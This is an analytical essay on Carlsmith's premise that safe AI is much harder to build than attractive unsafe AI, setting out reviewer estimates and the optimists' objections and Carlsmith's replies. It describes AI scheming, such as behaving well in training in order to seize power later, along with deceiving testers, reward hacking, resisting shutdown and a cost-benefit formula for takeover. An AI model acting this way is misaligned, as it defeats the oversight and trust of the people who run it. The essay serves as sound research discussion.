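# Is safe AI much harder to build than dangerous AI? Optimist objections to Carlsmith's alignment premise, and Carlsmith's replies

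## What the premise says and how much depends on it

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as their designers intend. An old worry in the field is that very capable systems with the wrong objectives might gather power at people's expense, and that people might be unable to take it back. Such systems would have a reason to do this because power helps with almost any objective. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) turned that worry into an argument with six premises and put a probability on each. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, was working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, at the time. In late 2025 he moved to the AI company Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

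The argument has six premises about the years to 2070, each of which takes the earlier ones as given. First, it will become feasible to build powerful AI agents of a certain kind (Timelines). Second, people will have strong incentives to build them (Incentives). Third, safe agents of this kind will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look good enough to use (Alignment Difficulty). Fourth, some of the unsafe agents will be used and will seek power in ways that do, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage (High-Impact Failures). Fifth, this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control (Disempowerment). Sixth, that loss of control will be an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic and lasting loss in what humanity's future could be worth (Catastrophe). The short names come from a survey that Open Philanthropy sent to outside reviewers.

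Many of the optimists' objections are to Alignment Difficulty. Several of the reviewers doubted it, and the machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope later did too. The strength of their objections depends a good deal on Carlsmith's definitions, which are narrower than the everyday meanings of the words he uses.

### The definitions

Carlsmith writes about APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means that the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means that it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model is good enough to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. Such a system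 could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop its operators from switching it off. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, makes plans but models only the game, so it is not an APS system.

Behaviour is misaligned, in this sense, when the designers did not intend it and it results from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that tries to make money but misjudges a stock has failed without being misaligned. Carlsmith's main illustration is an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply towns A and B, but in certain storms a flaw in its objectives leads it to send electricity only to town A. This behaviour is misaligned and may be very bad for town B, but it does not threaten humanity, because the system does not try to widen or protect its own control. If it broke into other computers to calculate better ways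 of supplying town A, or resisted engineers who tried to take it off the grid, that would be misaligned power-seeking. The term means gaining or keeping power in ways the designers did not intend, because of problems with the system's objectives.

A system is fully PS-aligned (PS for power-seeking) if it shows no misaligned power-seeking on any physically possible input. It is practically PS-aligned if it shows none on the inputs it will receive. Suppose the grid system would resist removal only in a kind of storm that never reaches its region. It would then be practically but not fully PS-aligned. Operators can help a system meet the practical standard by controlling where it works and what inputs it receives, but this doesn't help it meet the full standard. Alignment Difficulty is only about the practical standard, so it is a stronger claim than it would be if it were about full PS-alignment.

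### Two difficulties, compared

Carlsmith's premise is that practically PS-aligned APS systems will be "much harder to develop" than APS systems that would be practically PS-misaligned in use, "but which are at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway". He adds that the people who decide whether to deploy a system may not know which kind they have.

The clause about attractiveness matters because it limits which unsafe systems count. Safety nearly always takes extra work. A plane that flies is easier to build than one that flies safely, and an email program is easier to build than a secure one. If the premise compared safe APS systems with APS systems of any sort, this general fact would almost be enough to establish it. But a cleaning robot that kills its owner's cats does not sell, and Carlsmith expects developers to have trouble making a product at all where misalignment is obvious.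 The premise therefore concerns unsafe systems that do useful work, behave well in tests and go wrong afterwards.

The premise claims only that practically PS-aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones, so an objector could defeat it in either of two ways. One is to argue that practically PS-aligned systems are fairly easy to build. The other is to grant that they are hard to build and argue that attractive but unsafe systems are no easier, since ordinary testing would expose most bad candidates and the rest would have to fool their testers.

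Whether a system is attractive depends on buyers and rivals as well as on engineering, so two people could agree about every technical question here and still disagree about the premise. In an appendix, Carlsmith restates the argument without assuming strong incentives to build APS systems. He lowers his figure for Alignment Difficulty from 40% to 35%, because with weaker demand fewer unsafe systems would attract anyone.

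### Carlsmith's case for a gap

Developers can reach practical PS-alignment by shaping a system's objectives so that it does not seek power on some range of inputs, and keeping it away from inputs outside that range. The wider the range, the less they have to restrict the inputs. Carlsmith thinks both measures will run into problems, and most of his argument concerns the objectives.

Carlsmith calls one source of difficulty "problems with proxies". Developers cannot specify exactly what they want, so they train a system on something measurable that correlates with it. Optimizing hard for that measure can produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what they wanted. In one experiment, developers rewarded an AI system in a boat-racing game for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. In another, people rated a system's attempts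 to grasp an object, and it learned to place its hand so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The grasping case is directly relevant to training on human feedback, which rewards outputs that people rate highly. A high rating is weaker evidence of good behaviour when the raters cannot follow what the system is doing or when the system can mislead them.

Carlsmith concedes that these failures are generally easy to fix in weak systems on a limited range of inputs. He also allows that human feedback may in the end be enough, but he thinks developers would need to get by with a realistic amount of human supervision, capture people's preferences about behaviour they cannot directly understand, remove the incentive to manipulate the raters, and keep all this working, at a competitive cost, as systems grow more capable. He thinks capable systems will probably understand quite well what people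 want, and that the hard part is getting them to pursue it for its own sake.

Problems with search would remain even if the measure were perfect. Much of machine learning works by searching through many possible systems and keeping those that score well. This selects for good behaviour on the training cases, but different objectives can produce the same behaviour. The standard example is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans want sex, status and safety, and use birth control. Carlsmith also borrows an example from the AI researcher Evan Hubinger. Suppose developers train a system to reach the exit of a maze, and in every training maze a green arrow marks the exit. The system may learn to find the arrow instead. If it does, then in a maze where the arrow is somewhere else, it will go competently to the wrong place. It will have learned a different objective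 even though the developers scored it on exactly what they wanted, reaching the exit.

Carlsmith says it is an open empirical question how often systems will learn a stand-in objective instead of the intended one. A stand-in can be simpler to learn or give quicker feedback during training. But the systems that score best may be the ones that pursue the scoring criterion itself, especially once they are sophisticated enough to understand it, and developers can search for inputs that expose a bad objective.

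None of the systems in these examples sought power over anyone. Carlsmith connects wrong objectives to power-seeking through instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with many different objectives would all find power useful and so tend to seek it. His rudimentary example is an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek and were rewarded only for hiding or finding. The agents learned to seize and lock down the movable blocks and ramps, because the team that controlled them tended to win. But the game's designers had no wish to discourage this behavior, while designers of APS systems would discourage its equivalent. Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical hypothesis and lists it among the parts of his argument most likely to mislead.

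Other technologies have had hard safety problems too, and engineers have mostly solved them. Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect more trouble here.

- **Poor understanding.** Engineers make bridges safe partly by knowing the physics and designing each part to suit it. Developers of machine-learning systems choose the architecture, the data and the scoring, and then have to run experiments to find out what they have made. Even a good account of the internals might not let people predict an agent that thinks much better than they do.
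- **Systems that may deceive their testers.** A rocket does not try to look safer than it is. A strategically aware system with a bad objective might, if passing a test would bring it closer to that objective. Carlsmith cites an incident from simulated evolution. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from replicating faster, so he measured each mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted any that outpaced its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating during it. Nothing in them was planning anything. The test itself selected for organisms that could pass it.
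- **High stakes of error.** Aviation became safe through generations of crashes, each of them limited in its harm. Carlsmith thinks an engineered virus is a better comparison for a misaligned APS system, since it spreads and gets harder to contain as it goes. That leaves much less room for learning from mistakes.

Unlike the others, the last of these, high stakes, does not make a safe system harder to build. It raises the reliability that people should demand before using one, and it removes some of the trial and error that engineers usually rely on to reach that reliability.

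### How far Carlsmith himself believes it

Carlsmith expects full PS-alignment to be "very difficult", especially if developers keep searching for systems that score well without understanding them or directly controlling their objectives. He is much less sure that practical PS-alignment will be difficult, because it depends on how a system's abilities, objectives and surroundings interact, and people can work on all of these. For example, they might build specialised systems or systems with short-term objectives, or use other AI to help with monitoring. In 2021, he gave the premise, Alignment Difficulty, a 40% probability of being true.

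Carlsmith himself doubts both that safe systems are so hard to build and that unsafe systems people would still want to use are so easy to build. He finds it plausible that selecting very strongly against visible power-seeking during training "goes a long way", so long as people also keep realistic control over what the system can do and where it works. He also notes that pretending to be aligned is "a fairly specific behavior". The system has to care about getting deployed, deployment has to offer it enough, and the pretence has to go undetected by people who are looking for it. Unless a system deceives people successfully, he expects ordinary testing to reveal many of the problems ahead of time.

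Carlsmith stays at 40% partly because unsafe systems can reach the market without deceiving anyone. A developer that sees very profitable abilities may overestimate how well it can predict or control the system. A company or government that fears falling behind may knowingly take the risk, and some developers will be less careful than others.

### What the premise is worth in the arithmetic

Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises, in order, are 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. Their product is about 5%, his 2021 estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 from scenarios in which all six premises hold. If Alignment Difficulty were certain and the other five figures stayed the same, the product would be 12.8%, so each ten-point change in that premise moves the product by about 1.3 points. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher and one of the reviewers, gave the premise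 15%, which lowers the product to 1.9%. The philosopher David Thorstad gave it 0.1%, which lowers the product to 0.013%.

Doubt about this premise can thus reduce the estimate almost to zero, while certainty about it would only multiply the estimate by two and a half. Varying this premise alone is a little artificial, since someone who changes their mind about Alignment Difficulty will probably change their mind about the later premises too. The product also leaves out catastrophes that do not fit the premises, for which Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

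In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for each premise. If only Alignment Difficulty had changed, it would have had to rise to about 78% to bring the total to 10%. Shorter timelines could instead explain much of the increase. With Timelines and Incentives both at 100% and the other premises unchanged, the product is 9.9%.

Open Philanthropy published most of the reviewers' answers. It chose several reviewers because it expected them to disagree with Carlsmith in one direction or the other, so the spread of answers below doesn't show how common each view is among experts.

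| Reviewer | Credence in Alignment Difficulty | Product with Carlsmith's other five figures | Reviewer's own overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 0.1% | 0.013% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 15% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| David Wallace | 30% | 3.9% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 40% | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 50% | 6.4% | 3.5% |
| Ben Levinstein | 65% | 8.3% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 70% | 9.0% | 9% |
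| Daniel Kokotajlo | 75% | 9.6% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 75% | 9.6% | 30% |
| Anonymous 1 | 80% | 10.3% | 2% |

Nate Soares, another reviewer, gave 95% to a similar premise that assumed only Timelines, so his figure is not directly comparable to the others. A second anonymous reviewer gave no number for this premise.

As the last two columns show, a reviewer's credence in Alignment Difficulty is often a poor guide to their credence in the whole argument. Anonymous 1, a software engineer on an AI research team, had the highest credence in Alignment Difficulty in the table but put the whole argument at 2%, mainly because this reviewer saw only a 10% chance of High-Impact Failures. Aschenbrenner gave Alignment Difficulty the same credence as Carlsmith, but his total was a tenth of Carlsmith's. Thorstad's figures are tiny in both columns, but his total would still be below 0.01% with Carlsmith's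 40% for Alignment Difficulty, because he put Disempowerment at 0.5%.

The same pattern appears in a larger group. The forecasting company Good Judgment put the six premises to superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Carlsmith reported their final figures, from May 2023, in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). Each running product below is a figure multiplied by all those above it.

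| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Running product | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| High-Impact Failures | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters found Alignment Difficulty more likely than Carlsmith did. The product of their probabilities for the first three premises was twice his. For the first four, their product was 10% and his was 14%, so they thought a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking AI almost as likely as he did. They differed most from him on Disempowerment, where they expected people to contain the damage. When asked directly for the probability that all six premises hold, they gave 1%, which is higher than the product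 of their medians but below Carlsmith's 5%. Carlsmith reported that their written arguments did not change his mind much.

A person can therefore accept Alignment Difficulty and still not worry much about the conclusion. Garfinkel is the clearest example of someone whose optimism does come partly from doubting the premise. In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he called it "the most important point of disagreement" between himself and Carlsmith, and their estimates support this. He gave the premise 15% and Carlsmith gave it 40%, the widest proportional gap between them on any premise, though Timelines (30% against 65%) is not far behind. If he had accepted Carlsmith's 40%, his overall estimate would have risen from 0.4% to 1.1%.

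## Can feedback train power-seeking away?

Garfinkel doubts Alignment Difficulty mainly because he thinks that if developers consistently penalize violence, coercion and other ways of taking power, they may get systems that reject such things, even if the systems' objectives are flawed in other respects. He made this case at length in the review that Open Philanthropy published. In his replies, which are inserted between Garfinkel's paragraphs, Carlsmith conceded more of the argument than his 40% estimate might suggest.

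### Flawed objectives without power-seeking

Garfinkel accepted one version of instrumental convergence, that for the vast majority of objectives one could define over a detailed model of the world, the best strategy would include harmful ways of gaining power. But he saw no good reason to believe the claim in Carlsmith's report about the systems themselves, which was that if an APS system plans in pursuit of flawed objectives on some inputs, we should by default expect it to seek power in unintended ways on some inputs too.

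His counterexample is a planning system that learns mostly from human feedback. Its developers do not want it to kill its overseers or walk through doors marked "FIRE EXIT". They penalize anything close to violence in many situations, so the system learns to rate violent plans very badly. But the training environment has only one fire exit, so the system learns to avoid only that door. In a new building, it is misaligned because it occasionally walks through a fire exit, but it stays peaceful and does not seek power.

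Carlsmith's report discusses a similar case, in which an agent has a bad objective but never considers plans for gaining power. He thought training such an agent would be "a delicate dance", because it would have to keep overlooking something obvious from its own model of the world. Garfinkel replies that the agent can consider killing its overseer, correctly predict that this would keep it running, and still reject the plan because it involves killing.

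Carlsmith replied that the door-user's flaw is a missing constraint. An agent that cares too little about fire exits has no obvious reason to gather power, whereas an agent that wants to bring about some result in the world often does. He granted that his report had lumped the two cases together. He also thought Garfinkel might be right that it is better to ask directly how likely a system is to seek power than to ask first whether its objectives are exactly right. That matters for the premise because developers could then meet the practical standard even with many flaws left in a system's objectives.

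The example assumes that the lesson about violence generalizes well. Garfinkel uses a toy car to argue that the usefulness of power is no reason to doubt this. The car first starts its engine or leaves it off. If the engine is on, the car can change its speed at each later step. With three choices at each of five later steps, there are 243 possible journeys with the engine on and one with it off. With a hundred choices at each step, there are ten billion with the engine on. If someone picked the car's preferences over journeys at random, the chance that it would most prefer to stay off would fall from 1 in 244 to about 1 in ten billion. But a trainer who wants the engine off penalizes starting it in both cases, and the training is equally easy.

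Carlsmith later credited Garfinkel with a related point in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but that doesn't mean we should expect a particular car to fail, because someone chose how to arrange its parts. Carlsmith thought it was "a notably open empirical question" whether developers can choose an AI system's motivations with anything like that much control.

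Garfinkel conceded that his toy car is about the simplest possible case. A real system could gain power in many ways, and feedback would cover only a few of them. A system that learned to avoid doors with "EXIT" in green paint might walk through one with "EXIT" in red. But he thought feedback against every form of coercion would have to generalize extremely badly for a system to attempt world conquest. Very few policies (overall ways of turning inputs into actions) amount to successful conquest, so random errors in training alone would be unlikely to produce one, and something would have to push training strongly in that direction.

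### Good behaviour from bad reasoning

Mistaken feedback could in principle train a system to seek power. In the grasping experiment, people rewarded a robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. Garfinkel thought it a stretch to extrapolate from this to catastrophe, because an ordinary assistant's behaviour is so far from world conquest. A system moving from one to the other would pass through incompetent takeover attempts, smaller acts of violence and manipulation, and displays of skill that assistant work would never call for. Raters would have to reward such behaviour over a long period, until good behaviour and good ratings were hardly correlated.

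Carlsmith did not defend that route. He was much more worried that raters would reward good behaviour that came from bad reasoning. Suppose developers train a system to do science, and it acquires the objective of learning as much science as it can. Once it understands its situation, it may work out that people would stop it if it grabbed resources now, and that it will learn more in the end by behaving well until they can't. From then on it behaves well in training. The raters reward this, and in doing so they reinforce the reasoning behind it. (In the same reply, Carlsmith pointed to the researcher Ajeya Cotra's description of such systems as "schemers".)

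This reply avoids Garfinkel's argument about distance because nobody has to reward a visibly bad act. But the system has to acquire an objective that favours power, waiting has to be its best strategy, and people have to miss the deception. Carlsmith raised these doubts himself, calling it "a pretty specific kind of story" and saying he would feel a lot better if he knew that this kind of deception would never occur. The order of events in training also matters, because a system that acquires a firm aversion to power-seeking before it understands enough to pretend may never have a reason to start.

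### What evolution did and did not penalize

Carlsmith had also pointed to humans, most of whom will take power when they can get it easily enough. Most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, even though they wouldn't devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company. Garfinkel thought this showed little about AI, because human evolution often rewarded aggression. He recalled high-end estimates of historical violence which implied that people who passed on their genes had committed, on average, something like a quarter of a murder each. Developers would virtually never reward an AI system for opportunistic murder, and they could regularly reward it for giving up power, for example when it lets a particular person switch it off.

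Evolution also sometimes penalized aggression, through retaliation and ostracism. Garfinkel found it reassuring that even this mixed feedback left many people with a near-absolute refusal to do certain things. Most people, for example, would not kill an acquaintance with their bare hands even if it would achieve a goal they cherished. He expected consistent penalties to produce a stronger and more reliable refusal.

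Here Carlsmith largely agreed. He wrote that "maybe this works" and that it was one of his main sources of optimism. In a separate exchange with Soares, he gave some probability to the hypothesis that AIs "just do what you train them to do". He also told Soares that he did not see evolution as especially strong evidence about how hard the problem is for designers intelligently trying to avoid it. He drew a narrower lesson from evolution, that selecting for a result need not produce creatures that aim at it.

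His reservations were about what developers would be penalizing, and how well the lesson would last.

- **Near substitutes.** A capable system may find something that its training did not rule out and that serves the same purpose. Carlsmith's example is a system that has learned not to murder people and puts them into cryonic storage instead. He still listed this among the unsolved worries in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a later essay on AI systems that care about how they act as well as about results.
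- **Wanted forms of power.** An assistant may need to keep itself running and to learn useful new information. Developers therefore can't simply train an aversion to everything that looks like gaining power, and have to draw finer distinctions.
- **Growth in capability.** An aversion that works in a weak system may not be deep enough to survive when developers make the system much more capable. Some people think that rules about how to act are unnatural in very capable agents, or make them less effective. Carlsmith said he did not fully understand their reasons.

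### Couch potatoes and exploding trousers

Part of the disagreement is about whether it helps to describe AI systems in terms of objectives. Garfinkel gave the example of a couch potato who plays video games, runs errands and occasionally thinks about going to the gym before deciding to stay in. This person makes plans and understands what power is useful for, so he counts as a strategically aware planner. But his harmlessness does not seem to depend on low intelligence, extreme short-sightedness or a delicate balance among his desires. Garfinkel thought that talking about objectives makes it seem as if it does, as though designing a safe system were like strapping thousands of powerful rockets to an object without moving it, when one badly placed rocket would send it flying.

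Carlsmith replied that a couch potato does have objectives, such as watching good films and avoiding hassle, and would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars. The harder question was whether people could build something equally unthreatening that also outperformed humans at science, hacking and military strategy. Mild objectives might have effects in such a capable system that they never have in a person. But he added that some excellent scientists and engineers are otherwise rather like couch potatoes, so it wasn't hard to imagine improving an AI's scientific ability without making it much more power-seeking.

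Garfinkel also questioned the comparison of AI with aircraft and other dangerous technologies. Crashing is a natural way for a plane to fail. Someone could easily make exploding trousers by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but no sensible way of making trousers produces them by accident. He considered it an open question whether building a useful AI system that is very unlikely to kill everyone is closer to building a plane that doesn't crash or making trousers that don't explode. Carlsmith liked the example. He said that many people in the debate think power-seeking is a natural failure for strategically aware planners because power helps them achieve their objectives, and that if those people are wrong, "things are really looking up".

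### Why planning matters to both

Garfinkel was more worried about systems that plan, meaning that they improve their behaviour by simulating experiences instead of having them. He thought that anything a system can learn by planning it could also learn from enough real experience, but people can watch real experience. A Bond villain who had to learn world conquest by trial and error would not get far before someone noticed. He might get far if he could practise in a simulation that nobody else understood. Planning therefore weakens Garfinkel's argument about the distance between an assistant and a conqueror, because a system could learn much of what separates the two unobserved.

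Carlsmith used "planning" for any process in which a system chooses what to do by predicting the consequences. Planning matters to him because it is how a system would notice that power is useful. A system could learn to plan through ordinary training and then plan to do something that no one had rewarded. Garfinkel demanded something that pushes training towards conquest, and Carlsmith's answer is that training need only produce a planner with an objective that power would serve, because the planner can work out for itself that seeking power would help.

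They disagreed about which systems could do this. Garfinkel doubted that a simple feedforward network, which passes each input through a fixed series of layers, could plan. He used AlphaGo as an example. With its tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves, it can find a better move given more time. The network alone just produces the move that its training favours. He accepted that a network whose earlier states feed into its later ones might come to plan, but he wasn't confident. He wrote that the most relevant evidence would be models that do dramatically better with more "time to think".

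Reasoning models have since provided it. These language models write out a long train of thought before they answer. OpenAI released o1, the first well-known example, in September 2024, and reported that its scores on competition mathematics rose steadily with the time it spent thinking. Each pass through such a model is a fixed series of steps, but the model reads what it has written before it writes more, so it can test an approach, abandon it and try another. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, made these models much better at this without programmers writing the search procedure by hand.

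This supports Carlsmith's assumption that capable systems will plan, and it removes one of Garfinkel's reasons for doubt. Garfinkel also said the case for worry might be especially strong if planning emerged from training without anyone designing it, which is roughly what happened. But he was worried about simulations that people could not read, and reasoning models do much of their planning in ordinary language. Developers can search that text for plans to gain power, although it does not record all of the computation behind an answer. Trying several approaches to a mathematics problem shows that a model can plan, but not that it has any objective that power would help it achieve.

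### Does capability require control over goals?

Even if Garfinkel is wrong and safe systems are hard to build, Alignment Difficulty could still be false, because attractive but unsafe systems might be just as hard to build. Wallace suspected that learning to understand and shape an AI system's goals is closely connected with learning to build APS systems at all. Anonymous 1 suggested that making AI systems more capable might require better control over how they make decisions. An agent meant to run a company for a year is of little use if it drifts towards some other aim after a week. If developers have to prevent such drift to get a working product, they may solve much of the safety problem in the process.

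Wallace also doubted that people would teach goals to AI systems through anything as crude as training data. Belrose and Pope are optimistic for nearly the opposite reason, since they expect human data to give AI systems broadly human values. A critic of the premise therefore can't simply combine the two arguments. Developers have so far relied heavily on training data and rewards to make their most capable agents, which counts against Wallace's expectation about the method but doesn't settle his broader point about capability and control.

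Carlsmith's general point that safety takes extra work is an answer to this. People learned to cause a nuclear chain reaction before they learned to build a safe reactor. The answer is weaker for agents than for reactors, because Wallace suggests that making an agent useful and making it safe are largely the same work. But the overlap may be limited. Commercial pressure will lead companies to make their agents pursue the right goal in the situations that come up at work. It may not lead them to control what an agent would do with a rare chance to escape supervision, since an agent that would misuse the chance can be just as useful until it comes.

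### How strong is instrumental convergence?

Carlsmith said that the outlook would be much better if instrumental convergence were false. Thorstad has argued, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (a 2024 working paper) and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026), that nobody has established a strong enough version of it. Even if power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, it doesn't follow that a wide range of agents would pursue it, because agents have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: that many intelligent agents would probably pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently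 lose control.

Misalignment alone does not show that a system would disempower humans. A system that slightly overvalues situations in which people drink green tea is misaligned. To be willing to disempower humans, a system would have to care far too little about avoiding that outcome, or value something else enough to outweigh it. Thorstad accepts that systems learn flawed goals, but thinks that the known examples are far less serious than this and often involve very simple systems. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models do not interpret instructions with mindless literalism. It bears less on Carlsmith's argument, because he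 already expected capable systems to understand what people want. He was worried about whether they would pursue it, and an answer to a hypothetical question is little evidence of that.

Some researchers have tried to prove that agents tend to seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues produced the best-known result in 2021, showing roughly that keeping more options open is optimal for most ways of assigning rewards. For example, suppose a patient agent can either shut down for good or stay on and settle in any of three other states. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four outcomes, and shutting down gets the highest reward in only six of them. In the other 18, the agent does better by staying on.

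Thorstad replies by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states, the highest reward falls there in ten cases out of thirteen, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose Dreamland. Either this is true, and developers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or we can learn little about what an agent will want from the number of available states. Thorstad favours the second answer. There are many ways to harm an old lady crossing the road and few ways to help her, but this doesn't make a decently brought-up person likely to harm her. Garfinkel uses his toy car to make the same point about training. We can't predict what a system will do by counting possible goals unless the count reflects how training selects among them.

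Carlsmith's 2024 framework goes some way towards meeting these objections. It treats an attempt at takeover as a choice that an AI system makes by weighing costs and benefits. In rough symbols, the attempt is rational only if

p × (A − I) + (1 − p) × F > B

where p is the system's estimate of its chance of success, A is how much it values the world it would then control, I is how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, F is the value it places on trying and failing, and B is the value of its best peaceful alternative. If takeover is nearly certain to succeed, F hardly matters. If there are also many routes to takeover, the system can probably find one that its scruples don't rule out, so I is close to zero. All that remains is whether it prefers A to B, and even a small preference is enough.

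With a more limited system, the other terms matter. Carlsmith discusses a system that wants to make one paperclip and takes over the world to make sure it has succeeded. Say the system is already 99.9% sure that the paperclip exists, and an attempted takeover would make it certain but has a 1% chance of ending with the paperclip destroyed. If a paperclip is worth 1 and no paperclip is worth 0, the attempt has an expected value of 0.99 and doing nothing has an expected value of 0.999, so the system should do nothing. A system with only a few routes to power is also easier to deter, because developers can train it against those specific routes. Carlsmith thought that fairly imprecise training, such as penalties for obvious bad behaviour, might be adequate in some of these cases. Garfinkel had proposed something close to this three years earlier.

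In a discussion of the framework that year, Carlsmith said that instrumental convergence was "one of the weakest parts" of his original report. He still thought it reasonable to expect a planner with flawed objectives to seek power on some possible input. But practical PS-alignment depends on the inputs a system actually receives, and for those he thought the report offered "more of a catalog of challenges than a direct argument". He didn't think there was a very clean argument for expecting dangerous power-seeking from systems that couldn't take over very easily. Many APS systems might be like this, since the definition requires only that a system outperform the best humans at some powerful tasks.

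Carlsmith thinks something close to the classic argument still applies to systems that could take over easily. For these systems, feedback has a limitation that better raters would not remove. In a later essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations*, he called the most fundamental problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can penalize a system for trying to seize power in a test where it can't succeed, but they couldn't correct it after a real takeover, so its refusal has to carry over from the tests to the first real opportunity.

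## Do human data and access to the model's internals make alignment easy?

Garfinkel's hopes rest on consistent penalties for bad behaviour, which people also use on children and employees. Belrose and Pope think developers have far more power over an AI system than any parent or employer has over a person. In their late 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, they argue that even superhuman AI will remain much more controllable than humans for the foreseeable future. They give three main reasons. Developers can read and change every number inside a model. Models pick up human values from human text early on, before they are capable enough to be dangerous. And developers can copy, test and reset an AI system.

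They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, "a tail risk worth considering, but not the dominant source of risk". That estimate covers the whole path to extinction, so it is not a credence in Alignment Difficulty. Their essay is about how hard AI is to control, not Carlsmith's comparison between building safe and dangerous AI. But if they are right that safe systems are easy to build, his premise is false.

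The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks 1% would be too low even then, because people may not use the safe method, however easy it is (*Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, 2023). Someone who wants to win a war or invent a better solar cell may build an AI that wants this above all else, and others may think it unethical to build AIs with no aspirations of their own. This is a good objection to the 1% figure, but it doesn't support Alignment Difficulty, because the safe method would still be easy.

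### What gradient descent can reach

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. During training, a formula called the loss measures how far the model's output falls short of what the developers' data or ratings call for. Gradient descent calculates, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

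new weight = old weight − η × slope

Here η is the step size, and the slope is how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. With a slope of 2 and a step size of 0.01, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.48. Training repeats this update an enormous number of times.

Nobody can adjust a child's brain directly, the way developers can adjust a model's weights. Parents set an example, reward and punish, and sometimes the child does the opposite just to rebel. Belrose and Pope find it striking that such crude methods still produce mostly decent adults, and they expect direct adjustment of the weights to be much more reliable. They also think it deals with secret plots. If an AI is planning to kill its developers, they argue, the circuits that do the planning could be improving its performance instead, so gradient descent will repurpose them.

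Byrnes thinks this gives parents too much credit. In his view, children become kind mainly because evolution gave them innate drives to fit in and care about others. He guesses that writing down these drives would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode, and nobody knows what those lines are. Training on human feedback doesn't reproduce the drives, because it approximates what adults prefer. If he is right, the success of child-rearing is poor evidence of how a learner without those drives would turn out.

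Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, objects that having the weights is very different from understanding them. He expects researchers to work out eventually how models work inside, but he thinks they will learn from this how to make AI more capable before they learn how to align it. Pope replied that Soares had misread the argument, which has almost nothing to do with understanding. In Pope's view, gradient descent controls a system better than outside rewards do, even if the person running it has no idea how the system works.

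Pope is right that these are separate claims. Byrnes suggests that both sides drop the term "white box" and accept two facts: it might take decades to explain why a model wrote "apple" and not "banana", but developers can still train it to write "banana". The second fact somewhat weakens Carlsmith's worry about poor understanding, at least for behaviour that developers can measure.

But gradient descent reduces whatever loss the developers give it, even if that loss is flawed. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher who agrees with Belrose and Pope about the advantages of access to the weights, made this point in a comment under Byrnes's post. Precise optimization for high ratings may teach a model to slip in subtle errors that its raters miss. Or suppose a model knows that its raters press a thumbs-up button, and during training they press it exactly when they are happy. The model could come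 to value either the button presses or the raters' happiness, because both are simple ideas for a system that knows a lot about the world, and the ratings don't distinguish between them.

These are again Carlsmith's problems with proxies and search, and access to the weights alone solves neither. The argument about secret plots has the same limit. Gradient descent removes a plot if doing so improves the score, but the science system in Carlsmith's reply to Garfinkel scores well because of its plot. Belrose and Pope also attack the counting argument, which says that training probably yields schemers because many more possible goals lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour.

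### Knowing what people value and acting on it

Belrose and Pope argue that human values can't be very complicated, since nearly everyone in a society shares them and children learn them within a few years. Language models could already judge the morality of complex actions well in 2023. A model should therefore learn morality long before it learns how to overthrow a civilisation, and a model that is already moral will want to help its developers keep it that way.

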